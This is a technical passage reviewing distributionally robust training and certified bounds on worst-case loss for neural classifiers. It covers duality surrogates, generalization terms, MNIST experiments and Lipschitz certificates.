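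average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ σ√(8L_F Δ/T) + 2K²ε/λ

Here Δ is at least the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest value, L_F limits how fast the gradient of F changes, and K limits how fast the parameter gradient of the loss changes as the input moves.

The first term halves when T quadruples, which is the usual rate for training with a smooth non-convex loss. The second does not shrink with T, so the error from inexact inner searches remains however large T is. Both terms grow as γ approaches the threshold, because λ then approaches zero and L_F contains a term divided by λ.

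A small gradient means that training has reached a nearly stationary point, where small changes in θ hardly affect F, but θ may not be the best possible choice. The theorem therefore shows that training against the surrogate is about as well behaved as ordinary training, but it does not establish how low the final certificate will be.

### ReLU networks and smooth activations

The ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks, outputs max(0, t) for an input t. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so the gradient of the network's loss can also jump, in which case no finite L exists. Raising γ does not help where the loss's slope jumps upward, because the slope of the quadratic penalty changes gradually and cannot cancel the jump.

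Sinha and colleagues support the case against ReLU by proving that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. Their proof builds on work by Katz and colleagues on verifying such networks, and it encodes instances of the logic problem 3-SAT in a network's weights. Solving an instance means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. A fast method for finding the worst perturbation would therefore solve every instance fast.

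The result shows that the problem is hard for some ReLU networks, but a particular trained network may be easier. The proof covers perturbations in a box, where each input coordinate varies between two fixed values. It does not cover the penalized problem, although Sinha and colleagues cite the result as showing that the robust surrogate is NP-hard to compute.

They recommend smooth units such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs t for positive inputs and eᵗ − 1 for negative ones. An ELU's slope has no jumps and changes at a rate of at most 1. In a small experiment with two-dimensional data and a circular class boundary, their method produced a lopsided decision boundary with ReLUs and a symmetric one with ELUs.

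However, smoothness makes the inner problem easy only when L is small compared with the penalty. The function log(1 + e^(βt))/β, for example, is smooth for every positive β and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its slope changes at a rate of up to β/4, so a closer approximation to the ReLU has a larger L and needs a higher γ. Certificates for ReLU networks exist, but they rely on limits to how fast the loss can grow, which a later section explains.

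### Why provable budgets are small

The logistic example also shows why this approach works poorly for deep networks. If the score is wx, then L = w²/4, so γ must exceed w²/8. The slope of the loss is always less than w in size. Since an input moves by the slope divided by 2γ, it moves less than 4/w, a limit that shrinks as w grows.

If the score passes through five layers that each double their input, the overall weight is w = 32 and L = 256. The penalty must exceed 128, and every input moves less than 0.125. With only one such layer, w = 2, L = 1, and inputs can move by up to 2.

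A simple way to prove a bound on L is to multiply the largest amplification of each layer. The result is usually well above the true L, because in real networks the layers do not all amplify the same input as much as they can. A higher L requires a higher γ, which reduces the achieved budget, the one at which the certificate is exact. This budget is an average of squared distances, so if the gradients stay about the same, it is roughly proportional to 1/γ². If the provable L is ten times too high and γ is raised tenfold to match, the budget shrinks by a factor of about 100.

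The high γ makes the certificate loose at larger budgets. In the logistic example, γ = 3 gives a bound of 3.03 at ρ = 1, more than two and a half times the true worst case. The achieved budget at that penalty is only 0.0004. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their optimization theorem applies only to small amounts of robustness and leave certified training against large perturbations as an open problem.

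### Later training methods

Later work on distributional training of classifiers has mostly raised accuracy under attack without computing a certificate. After each training batch, Bui and colleagues compare the average transport cost of the perturbed inputs with the budget and use the slope rule from the previous section to move γ toward its best value. They also replace the hard limit on each perturbation with a cost that rises steeply beyond the limit, and apply the idea to several established training methods.

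On CIFAR-10, their version of projected-gradient training raised accuracy from 42.5% to 44.8% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The gain was much larger on MNIST when the attack was stronger than in training. At a pixel change of 0.375, compared with 0.3 in training, accuracy was 79.2% instead of 6.8%, but it fell to 3.8% at 0.425. This sharp drop is a reason not to extrapolate accuracy from one attack strength to another.

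Bui and colleagues also tried Sinha and colleagues' method but could not get reasonable performance from it. They tested it against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and Sinha and colleagues had already reported that the method did worse than others against large attacks of this kind. The result therefore provides little evidence about the small Euclidean shifts that the original guarantee covers.

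In 2023, Bai and colleagues considered exact training over a Wasserstein ball computationally infeasible and instead approximated the worst-case loss by the ordinary loss plus εG, where ε is the radius and G is the root mean square of the gradient norms over the data. They turned this into a training method in a 2025 paper. With Euclidean distance and p = 2, the approximation moves each input by ε/G times its gradient norm. To first order, a penalty of γ = G/(2ε), recalculated as the network changes, would produce the same move.

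The approximation requires only that the loss be Lipschitz, so it also applies to ReLU networks, whose gradients can be discontinuous. But G depends on the whole training set and changes with every update, so Bai and colleagues re-estimate it for each batch from a random tenth of the data, which is unnecessary when γ is fixed.

Fine-tuning five CIFAR-10 networks that were already robust to pointwise attacks raised accuracy under a distributional attack for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Pointwise accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three networks whose original training had used extra data, and rose for the other two. The training and test attacks were of the same type, so the networks may have partly adapted to that type of attack. The method provides no certificate because it uses a first-order approximation, which is not an upper bound. Even a proved reduction in worst-case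 loss would not determine the effect on accuracy, as Le and colleagues show for cross-entropy.

Some recent papers use the same duality to bound quantities other than worst-case loss under distribution shift. In *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025) place the ball around a distribution of model parameters. Their theorem bounds the loss on new data from the original population, so it doesn't cover shifted inputs.

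*Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee under distribution shift for learned optimization algorithms, not classifiers. The guarantee covers new problems whose distribution stays within a Wasserstein ball around the training problems. The radius the proof needs can be conservative when the algorithm runs for many steps, because it then shrinks very slowly as the number of training problems grows.

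## From the sample to the population

By duality, the worst-case loss over a ball around the population P₀ is at most γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)] for any penalty γ. Nobody can compute this number, because P₀ is unknown. A developer can only average the surrogate over n examples, so a certificate for the population must also allow for

gap = E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)] − average of φ_γ over the n examples

For a network fixed in advance, the gap between the average surrogate loss on n examples and its population mean is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. But training adjusts θ to lower the average on these same examples, so the training average tends to be too low. A valid certificate therefore requires either a bound on the gap that holds for every θ at once or examples not used in training.

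### One bound for every network

The main theorem of Sinha and colleagues takes the first course. Suppose the loss lies between −M and M for all parameters and inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the following holds for all θ and all ρ ≥ 0 at once:

worst-case loss around P₀ ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ over the training sample + ε_n(t)

ε_n(t) = b₁γ√(M/n) ∫₀¹ √(log N(Mu)) du + b₂M√(t/n)

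The last term allows for an unlucky draw of the sample. The integral is needed for the bound to hold for every θ. It depends on the covering number N(r), the smallest number of loss functions such that every loss function in the class is within r of one of them at every input.

Covering numbers appear in the bound because of a counting argument. For a class of N networks, the chance that at least one has a large gap is at most N times the largest chance for a single network. The single-network chance falls exponentially as n grows, so allowing for all N networks raises the bound only to about M√(log N/n). The argument extends to an infinite class by comparing each network with its nearest neighbour in a finite cover, and the integral combines covers of different fineness.

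The same cover works for the surrogates, because if two losses differ by at most r everywhere, their penalized maxima also differ by at most r. The losses must be close even at inputs that never occur in the data, because the adversary can move examples there.

Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for all γ at once, but their short proof discusses only variation in θ. This makes no difference to a developer who fixes γ before seeing the data. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, put an explicit price on choosing γ afterwards. For losses in [0, M], they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²), for every network in the class,

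worst-case loss around P₀ ≤ min over γ ≥ 0 of {(γ + 1)ρ + average of φ_γ + M√(log(γ + 1)/n)} + (24C + Mt)/√n

Here C is the integral of √(log N(u)) over all u. The extra ρ is the most that rounding γ up to a whole number can add. This term multiplies the certificate's slope by 4/3 at γ = 3 and by 3.7 at γ = 0.37, the value for the MNIST network of Sinha and colleagues.

Lee and Raginsky's theorem requires bounded inputs but not smooth gradients, so it applies to ReLU networks. They also show that if the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the best γ for the network with the lowest worst-case loss is at most K/ε^(p−1). A developer can therefore run the fixed-penalty method on a grid of γ values below that limit.

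Their bound on how far the trained network falls short of the best network in the class is less satisfactory. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) points out that the original bound grew without limit as the radius went to zero, and that a revised version did not depend on the radius at all, so it failed to recover the usual bound at radius zero.

### How large the term is

A network with d parameters in a bounded set has a log N that grows in proportion to d. Sinha and colleagues derive

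ε_n(t) = b₁√(dM/n) + b₂M√(t/n)

In this version, M is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the parameters times the diameter of the parameter set, plus a bound on the loss at one reference setting of the parameters.

With a million parameters and 60,000 training examples, √(d/n) is about 4.1. By comparison, a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, and the zero-one loss never exceeds 1. The term is therefore useless at this size, even before multiplying by b₁ and √M. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take 100 examples per parameter, or 100 million in total. Users also could not compute the bound exactly, because the constants b₁ and b₂ have no stated values.

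Sinha and colleagues cite the dependence on covering numbers and dimension as the reason for their warning about security-critical use. The term must cover the worst network in the class, so the trained network's real gap may be much smaller than 4.

### The achieved budget on new data

The achieved budget ρ̂ is an average over the training sample. Sinha and colleagues also prove that ρ̂ is close to its population value, the average transport cost of the same adversary's perturbations on fresh data. The robustness reached in training therefore carries over to new examples. The certificate is valid without this result, since it covers every ρ.

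Its proof relies on the strong concavity of the inner problem. When θ changes a little, the maximizing input moves by at most a constant times that change, divided by λ = 2γ − L. A finite cover of the parameter set therefore controls the transport costs of all networks. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the difference between the two averages is at most

4B√((t + log N_Θ)/n)

where N_Θ is the size of the cover. If the loss lies in [0, M] and is Lipschitz in the input, B is M/γ. No move can cost more than this, because the adversary never pays more in penalty than it gains in loss.

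The theorem has the same weakness, since log N_Θ again grows in proportion to d. If log N_Θ is about a million and n is 60,000, the bound is about 16B, although the average cost cannot exceed B.

### Certifying with held-out examples

If the weights and γ are fixed before anyone looks at a fresh test sample, the bound no longer depends on the number of parameters. One more step then extends the certificate around that sample to the population.

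Suppose the loss lies in [0, M]. The surrogate is at least the ordinary loss and at most the highest possible loss, so it also lies in [0, M]. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values in this range can fall below its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case loss around P₀ ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ over the fresh examples + M√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.015M, regardless of how many parameters the network has. The bound holds for all budgets ρ at once because its only random part, the average surrogate, does not depend on ρ. To try ten values of γ and keep the lowest bound at the same overall confidence, a user can allow each value a failure probability of 0.1%, which raises the last term to 0.019M.

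The examples must be independent draws from P₀, and nobody may have used them to select the network or tune γ. A public test set that researchers have used for years to select models does not strictly qualify. Even with fresh data, each surrogate must also be a proved upper bound, as the previous section explained. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) notes that Sinha and colleagues' method is tractable only for small networks, whose smoothness can be bounded.

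The extra term also increases with M, the upper limit on the loss. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true label approaches zero. A fixed network does have a maximum loss on images with a fixed pixel range, but the provable limit may be large. At M = 100, the extra term is 1.5.

The alternative is to clip the loss, replacing any value above M with M. Clipping at 10 makes the extra term 0.15 and gives all probabilities below about 0.0045% the same loss. It also makes the gradient jump where the loss reaches M, so theorems that assume a smooth loss no longer apply.

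The loss clipped at M can still be certified. The slope only drops at the kink, so clipping does not create a second peak in the inner problem. No new search is needed. The clipped loss never exceeds either the original loss or M, so its surrogate never exceeds the smaller of φ_γ and M. Averaging that smaller value over the fresh examples gives a valid certificate for the clipped loss. This certificate does not bound the cross-entropy, whose average may depend heavily on a few examples with very large losses.

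### A ball wide enough to contain the population

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead use a ball around the sample that probably contains P₀, so their guarantee fails no more often than the ball misses P₀. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* uses a model to predict the radius from features of the dataset, but the guarantee still requires the predicted radius to be at least the true distance with the stated probability.

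How large the radius must be follows from a concentration inequality, which *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) writes out. For inputs of dimension m and a radius ε of at most 1,

probability that the ball contains P₀ ≥ 1 − c₁exp(−c₂nε^max(m,2))

When m is above 2, ε must shrink like n^(−1/m) to keep the failure probability fixed as n grows. This is because n points in m dimensions lie roughly n^(−1/m) apart, so most of the population's mass is about that far from the nearest example.

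MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the required radius shrinks with the number of images N as N^(−1/784). With 60,000 images, it is only about 1.4% smaller than with one. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), halving the radius takes 2^(m/p) times as much data, which is a factor of about 10²³⁶ for p = 1 and m = 784.

With squared distance as the cost, a radius of 0.99 gives a budget of about 0.97. At γ = 0.37, this budget adds 0.36 to the certificate before the certificate covers any shift. The true radius also depends on c₁ and c₂, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that such radii may involve unknown constants of the distribution and be overly conservative.

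### Avoiding the dimension of the input

Containing P₀ is a stronger condition than the guarantee requires, because it would make the bound hold for every possible loss function. A developer needs the bound to hold only for the losses that the network class can produce.

For a single smooth loss and p = 2, the worst-case loss over a small radius ε exceeds the average loss by about εG, where G is the root mean square of the gradient norms. The sample average typically differs from the population average by about σ/√n, where σ is the loss's standard deviation. A radius of a few times σ/(G√n) is therefore enough to cover this difference. This radius shrinks at the rate 1/√n, which does not depend on the input dimension.

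*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) extends this reasoning to whole classes of losses for p between 1 and 2. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss around the sample exceeds the population loss for all θ at once, apart from a remainder of order 1/n. For p = 2, the analysis assumes Lipschitz gradients, which generally excludes ReLU networks.

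The remainder disappears in the work of Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*. Their proof turns the sampling error into lost budget. Let s be the largest value of gap/γ over all the losses and penalties concerned. For each γ,

γρ + average of φ_γ ≥ γ(ρ − s) + E_P₀[φ_γ(Z)]

Minimizing both sides over γ shows that the worst-case loss around the sample at budget ρ is at least the worst-case loss around the population at budget ρ − s. This step requires a positive lower limit on the best γ, since dividing by a tiny γ would make s very large. Much of the proof establishes that limit.

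The sample's worst-case loss at radius ε also bounds the loss on every distribution within a budget of ε² − εε_n of the population, where ε_n is of order 1/√n. If the constant in ε_n were 1, a radius of 0.5 and 60,000 examples would give a budget of 0.248, compared with ε² = 0.25. The result requires a radius below about half of a critical value. Above the critical value, the adversary can move all the data to the inputs where some loss in the class is highest, so the worst-case loss no longer depends on the data.

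Azizian and colleagues assume twice-differentiable losses. This assumption allows networks with smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent but excludes ReLUs. It also excludes the ELUs that Sinha and colleagues recommend, because an ELU's second derivative jumps at zero.

Le and Malick (2024) remove this restriction in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. They allow any continuous loss and transport cost, provided that inputs and parameters stay within bounded sets and the model class is not too rich, so ReLU networks qualify. However, the transport cost of changing a label must be finite, and they suggest a fixed cost for each changed label.

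Their guarantee requires a budget above α/√n. For squared distance, the corresponding radius is of order n^(−1/4), larger than the n^(−1/2) of Azizian and colleagues. The table compares the rates for 784 pixels and p = 2, without constants.

| Examples | Ball contains the population, n^(−1/784) | Continuous losses, n^(−1/4) | Twice-differentiable losses, n^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.986 | 0.064 | 0.0041 |
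| 6,000,000 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.00041 |

For large networks, the constants undo much of this gain. Le and Malick give

α = 48(M + 1/γ₀)(I + 2/γ₀) + (2M/γ₀)√(2 log(2/δ))

where γ₀ is the lower limit on the penalty and I measures the richness of the class. For a network I is proportional to √d. If the factor of proportionality and M are both 1, a million parameters make α at least 48,000. With 60,000 examples, the required budget is then above 196. Erasing an MNIST image of average length costs about 85.

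The theorem also proves only that a positive γ₀ exists. Le and Malick estimate it for linear and logistic regression but not for deep networks, so a user can't compute the radius for a trained deep network. Their result applies to ReLU networks in principle but doesn't yet provide a certificate for one. The held-out bound concerns a single network, so it doesn't involve γ₀ or √d.

Linear classifiers are easier because they depend on the input only through a single score. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) uses this to prove guarantees with a radius of order 1/√n for every p ≥ 1, and for risk measures other than the average loss. The argument does not apply to deep networks.

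A low worst-case loss also requires a class that contains a good predictor. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) includes the error from approximating an unknown function with a Lipschitz-constrained network. For a function of smoothness a with m inputs, its bound on the excess worst-case loss shrinks like n^(−a/(2m+3a)) in the sample size n, up to a logarithmic factor. With 784 inputs and a = 1, this is n^(−1/1571), so the bound again depends on the input dimension when the class must be rich enough to approximate any function of that smoothness.

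### Choosing a radius for the shift

A radius that shrinks with the sample size protects against sampling error but eventually leaves no room for a shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, find that most existing guarantees are of this kind. They instead bound the excess loss of the trained model on one particular target distribution, using the Wasserstein distance with p = 1. With K as the loss's Lipschitz constant and r as the radius,

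excess loss on the target ≤ K × (distance from the target to the ball around P₀) + penalty that grows with r + remainder independent of r

Ordinary training has no such penalty, but its first term is K times the full distance from P₀ to the target. Raising r shrinks the first term until the ball reaches the target, and raising it further only increases the penalty. The best radius is therefore at most the size of the shift, which cannot be determined from the training sample. So Li and colleagues assume partial knowledge of the shift, and their analysis favours a Wasserstein ball when the shift's size is known but its direction is not.

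## Certificate and measured worst case compared

The theorems so far prove that a certificate lies above the worst-case loss, but not how far above it lies for a trained network. Sinha and colleagues examined this gap for two networks, a tiny one on artificial data and a small one on MNIST. For each, they plotted their certificate alongside the highest loss a gradient search could reach on test data.

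### The ring-shaped boundary

The artificial data are points in the plane, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. A point's label depends on whether its distance from the origin exceeds √2. Sinha and colleagues deleted every point between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin, leaving an empty ring between the class in the central disc and the class outside. About 70% of the remaining points lie in the disc.

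The network has two hidden layers, of four and two units, and two output scores, for a total of 28 parameters. Sinha and colleagues trained it with γ = 2 and compared it with networks trained in the ordinary way and with the fast-gradient method, which moves each training input a fixed distance in a single step along the gradient. They set that distance to the square root of the achieved budget, so that both adversaries moved inputs by the same average squared distance.

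Because most points lie inside the ring, an adversary does the most damage by pushing inner points outwards. A robust boundary should therefore lie far out, and distributional training moved it farther out than the other two methods did, with both ELUs and ReLUs. At γ = 2, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network. The ReLU network lacked this property, and Sinha and colleagues attribute its lopsided boundary to the missing guarantee. Their explanation is plausible, but they show only one network of each kind, and networks this small can differ considerably between training runs.

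### Computing the two curves

The certificate is the line γρ + average surrogate, drawn for all budgets ρ, where γ keeps its training value and the robust surrogate is averaged over the training sample. As explained in the duality section, this line is exact for the training sample at the achieved budget and too high at other budgets.

The measured curve comes from the test sample and takes more work:

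1. Choose a penalty for the attacker, which may differ from the training penalty.
2. Run gradient ascent on the penalized loss from every test example.
3. Record the average squared distance moved and the average loss at the end points, and plot the second against the first.
4. Repeat with other penalties. Lower ones allow longer moves and give points farther to the right.

If the ascent finds the true maxima, each point is the exact worst-case loss around the test sample at that budget.

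For the ELU network on the ring data, the certified bound nearly equaled the measured worst-case loss at the achieved budget, and it also held at other budgets. Sinha and colleagues plot the gap but do not report it numerically.

The MNIST network has three convolutional layers, with 8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. All its hidden units are ELUs. The penalty γ was 0.04 times the average length of an image vector (9.21), or about 0.37. The network classified at least 99% of test images correctly, as did the networks from ordinary training and from three other adversarial methods, so robustness at this level reduced accuracy only slightly. The certificate again lay above the measured worst case. Sinha and colleagues call it almost tight for the ring data, but for MNIST they stress only that it holds.

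### What contact between the curves can show

The plotted line leaves out the statistical term from the previous section. This may matter little for the ring network, because √(d/n) would be about 0.05 if there were 10,000 examples for its 28 parameters. For a convolutional network, the term could easily exceed every loss on the plot. Without the term, no theorem guarantees that a line computed from training images also bounds the loss around test images. The line did bound that loss here, which is good evidence that the gap between sample and population was far smaller for these networks than the general bound allows.

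The plots are weaker evidence that the search found the worst perturbations. At the achieved budget, the height of the line is the average loss on perturbed training examples, and the height of the curve is the average loss on perturbed test examples. The same kind of gradient ascent produced both sets of perturbations. If it misses perturbations with higher loss in both samples, both averages are too low and the gap between the line and the curve looks just as small.

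The logistic example from the section on training shows how this can happen. Its only data point is x = 0.9. With γ = 1, ascent stops at the nearer of two peaks and gives the line 0.031 + ρ, which is not a valid certificate. Suppose we then measure the worst case by ascent from the same point at a range of penalties. Above a penalty of about 0.55, the search stops at a nearby peak and uses a budget of less than 0.08. At 0.55 the nearby peak no longer exists, so the search continues to x = −2.74 and the budget used jumps to 13.2.

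| Budget ρ | Line from the search at γ = 1 | Loss measured by the search | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1.03 | no point | 1.14 |
| 13.2 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

The line touches the measured curve at the achieved budget and no measured point lies above it, but at ρ = 1 the line is below the true worst case. Although it isn't guaranteed to, a plot for thousands of images is more likely to reveal such an error, because different images move off their nearby peaks at different penalties and the measured budgets fill the gap.

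The measured curve is more reliable to the left of the achieved budget than to the right. To the left, the attacker's penalty is roughly at or above the training penalty, where the inner problem is easiest. To the right, the penalty is lower, and the search for the worst case becomes less reliable as the budget grows. The measured curve there is only a lower bound on the worst case, so part of the gap between it and the certificate may come from a weak search rather than a loose certificate.

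### How far the concavity check reaches

If the loss cannot exceed M, the certificate can still account for the 2% of MNIST training images that failed the concavity check at γ = 0.37. A user can set the surrogates of those images to M, which provably raises the average by at most 0.02M. For a loss clipped at 10, that is at most 0.2, which is probably more than the ordinary loss of a network with 99% accuracy.

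The 98% that passed are harder to settle, because a higher peak may lie away from the image. An adversary gains from any move that raises the loss by more than 0.37 times the squared distance. Suppose an image has almost no loss, but the network gives the true label a probability of only 1% at a nearby input, for a loss of 4.6. The adversary gains by moving to that input if it is within a distance of 3.5, which is more than a third of the length of an average MNIST image. A complete check would have to rule out higher peaks throughout a region of that size.

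A proof could instead limit the second derivative of the loss everywhere. With squared distance as the cost and γ = 0.37, the limit L must be below 0.74. Methods for proving such limits have improved since 2017. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives global curvature bounds for a network and uses them to solve a related dual problem, the distance from one input to the decision boundary. According to the paper, the certificate becomes vacuous if the bounds are much larger than the true curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes curvature bounds for general sequential networks from the bounds of their parts, and a developer can add the result to the training objective to keep curvature low.

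For cross-entropy, low curvature in the network's scores would not be enough, since the loss itself curves as the scores change. If the score vector changes by at most K per unit of input distance, and its derivative by at most H, then the second derivative of the loss is at most

K²/2 + √2·H

Even with H = 0, this formula proves concavity at γ = 0.37 only if K is below about 1.2. Sinha and colleagues report no such limits for their network, so their MNIST line has not been proved to be a true certificate, even for the training sample.

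Sinha and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the penalty halved to about 0.18 and plotted the same two curves. Strong concavity then failed at more than 10% of the images, and they state that they no longer have a guarantee in that setting.

### Small and large attacks

Sinha and colleagues also attacked the MNIST networks with projected-gradient search, which limits how much each image can change separately. At the original penalty, every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one. The distributionally trained network was the most robust under both Euclidean limits and limits on the change to each pixel, even though another network was trained on projected-gradient perturbations.

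They then ran the penalized adversary on all five networks. At equal penalties, the average squared distance it moved the test images differed by orders of magnitude between networks and was smallest for the distributionally trained one. Each move equals the gradient of the loss divided by 2γ, so short moves mean small gradients. Small gradients may reflect real stability, or a loss surface on which gradient search fails to find higher losses. The altered 8 described earlier, and similar results for other digits, favour the first explanation.

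The advantage faded with larger budgets, and the methods were harder to tell apart at half the penalty and under stronger attacks. Sinha and colleagues also trained networks at a series of penalties γ and tested them against one fixed adversary. Each further cut in γ added less robustness, which they link to the growing difficulty of the inner problem.

The distributional method's least favourable results came from a comparison with networks trained against per-pixel attacks. With small training budgets, it performed about as well as they did. With large budgets, it did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially per-pixel ones. The way Sinha and colleagues matched the budgets may have contributed to this. They set the competitors' pixel limit to the average largest pixel change that the Euclidean adversary made. That adversary concentrates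 its changes on a few pixels, so the limit was relatively high and prepared the competitors for large attacks.

Sinha and colleagues reply that their work is about small perturbations. They add that a large per-pixel attack can make an image unrecognizable to people, so withstanding one gives little assurance of security. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it also limits the evidence for the certificate to shifts that people would hardly notice.

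### Later tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the MNIST comparison or the same comparison for a larger image classifier. In 2022, a survey table in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* listed MNIST as the largest dataset for this certificate.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) came closest to a replication in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*. They add Gaussian noise to every input and apply the dual bound to the average loss over the noise. Averaging smooths the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the noise has standard deviation σ, the gradient of the averaged loss is Lipschitz with constant 2M/σ², whatever activation the network uses. The method therefore also works in principle for ReLU networks.

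On MNIST they also plotted a certificate line beside a measured worst case, and took the gap between the two as a measure of tightness. But because they computed both from the test set, the two numbers are equal by algebra at the budget the adversary uses at the certificate's own γ, however good or bad the search is. Their plot also lacks the comparison between training and test data that made the original informative.

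Their penalties, which range from 0.25 to 5, are also far below the level at which the theory guarantees a single peak. For squared distance, the guarantee requires γ ≥ M/σ². This threshold is 100 when σ = 0.1 and M = 1, and it is higher for cross-entropy because that loss can exceed 1. The averaged loss may be much smoother than the general formula implies, but they did not prove that it is.

Yang and colleagues also count the noise as part of the shift, so it uses some of the budget. Several of their MNIST runs set σ = 0.05, which adds 784 × 0.0025 = 1.96 to the average squared distance for a 784-pixel image. This leaves the adversary a smaller set of distributions to choose from, which explains their theorem that noise never raises the worst-case loss at a given ρ. The radii they list for MNIST run from 0.21 to 0.84, which corresponds to budgets of at most 0.71. The noise alone would use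 more than that, so the listed values seem to leave the noise out.

Yang and colleagues also trained larger networks with the original method of Sinha and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They replaced the ReLUs with ELUs to meet the method's smoothness condition. They compared only accuracy under attack, and their own method did better at every penalty. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that Sinha and colleagues' method improved only marginally on ordinary training. It attributes this to the failure of the convexity condition the method relies on. Le and colleagues and Bai and colleagues also studied larger classifiers, but tested them only with attacks.

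A related certificate has been applied to larger datasets in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2024) bound a model's loss on a new population of clients. Each existing client computes the worst-case loss around its own data at several budgets, and a server then finds the division of the total budget among clients that gives the highest average loss. They simulated 1,000 clients with 1,000 images each, using four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and shifted each client's images by applying a different random linear distortion. They report that their Wasserstein bounds held and remained tight under the kind of adversary Sinha and colleagues defined.

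This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the question for the original certificate. The Wasserstein plots show the share of clients whose loss exceeds each level, but the corresponding theorem covers only the average loss. Najafi and colleagues also treat each client's computation as a convex problem at any budget, citing Sinha and colleagues. But that result requires a smooth loss and a sufficiently high penalty, and a client may need a lower penalty to meet a prescribed budget.

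## Upper bounds from how fast the loss can grow

A certificate built from robust surrogates needs the global maximum of every inner problem, and gradient ascent reliably finds it only when the loss is smooth and the penalty is high. A known limit on how much the loss can rise over a given distance makes this search unnecessary, because it covers every possible move. Such limits also exist for ReLU networks. The resulting bounds are usually looser than those from robust surrogates.

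### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs with the same label. K is then a Lipschitz constant of the loss itself, whereas the L of the earlier sections limited how fast the gradient changes. Take any distribution Q within ε of P at order p = 1, and a coupling M whose average distance is at most ε. Then

E_Q[ℓ(Z′)] − E_P[ℓ(Z)] = E_M[ℓ(Z′) − ℓ(Z)] ≤ K·E_M[d(Z, Z′)] ≤ Kε

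The average loss plus Kε is therefore a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss. The ball for p = 1 contains the balls of the same radius for all larger p, so the bound also holds for p = 2 and for pointwise attacks.

Duality gives the same bound. With plain distance as the transport cost and γ = K, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move. Every surrogate therefore equals the ordinary loss, and the dual bound is the average loss plus Kε.

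The logistic example shows how the Lipschitz certificate compares with the earlier surrogate certificate. The loss is log(1 + e^(−4x)), and the only data point is 0.9, where the ordinary loss is 0.027. The slope of the loss never exceeds 4, so K = 4. At p = 2 and a budget of 1, the Lipschitz certificate is 4.03, the surrogate certificate with γ = 3 is 3.03, and the true worst-case loss is 1.14. At a budget of 0.0004, the Lipschitz certificate is 0.107 and the surrogate certificate is 0.029. Above a budget of about 1.8, the Lipschitz certificate is the lower of the two, because Kε grows in proportion to the square root of the budget while γρ grows in proportion to the budget. A user who computes both certificates can use the lower one.

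### Moving a sliver of mass very far

At p = 1, the Lipschitz certificate is exact for this logistic loss if x can take any value. With ε = 1, the adversary can move 1% of the mass a distance of 100 to the left, which gives an average loss of 3.99. Moving 0.01% of the mass a distance of 10,000 gives 4.03, which equals the certificate to two decimals. The loss is almost flat near 0.9, but this flat stretch is a tiny part of a very long move, so the average slope over the move approaches 4.

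In general, the certificate is exact at p = 1 if the loss keeps rising at the rate K along some endless path. In Gao and Kleywegt's terms, the loss's growth rate must equal its Lipschitz constant. The same argument fails at p = 2, because moves are then penalized by the square of their length.

Image data does not allow such long moves. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two images with 784 pixels are at most √784 = 28 apart. If the input in the logistic example had to stay between −1 and 1, the longest move to the left would be 1.9, and it would raise the loss by 2.10 per unit of distance. The worst-case loss at p = 1 and ε = 1 would then be 2.13, about half the certificate.

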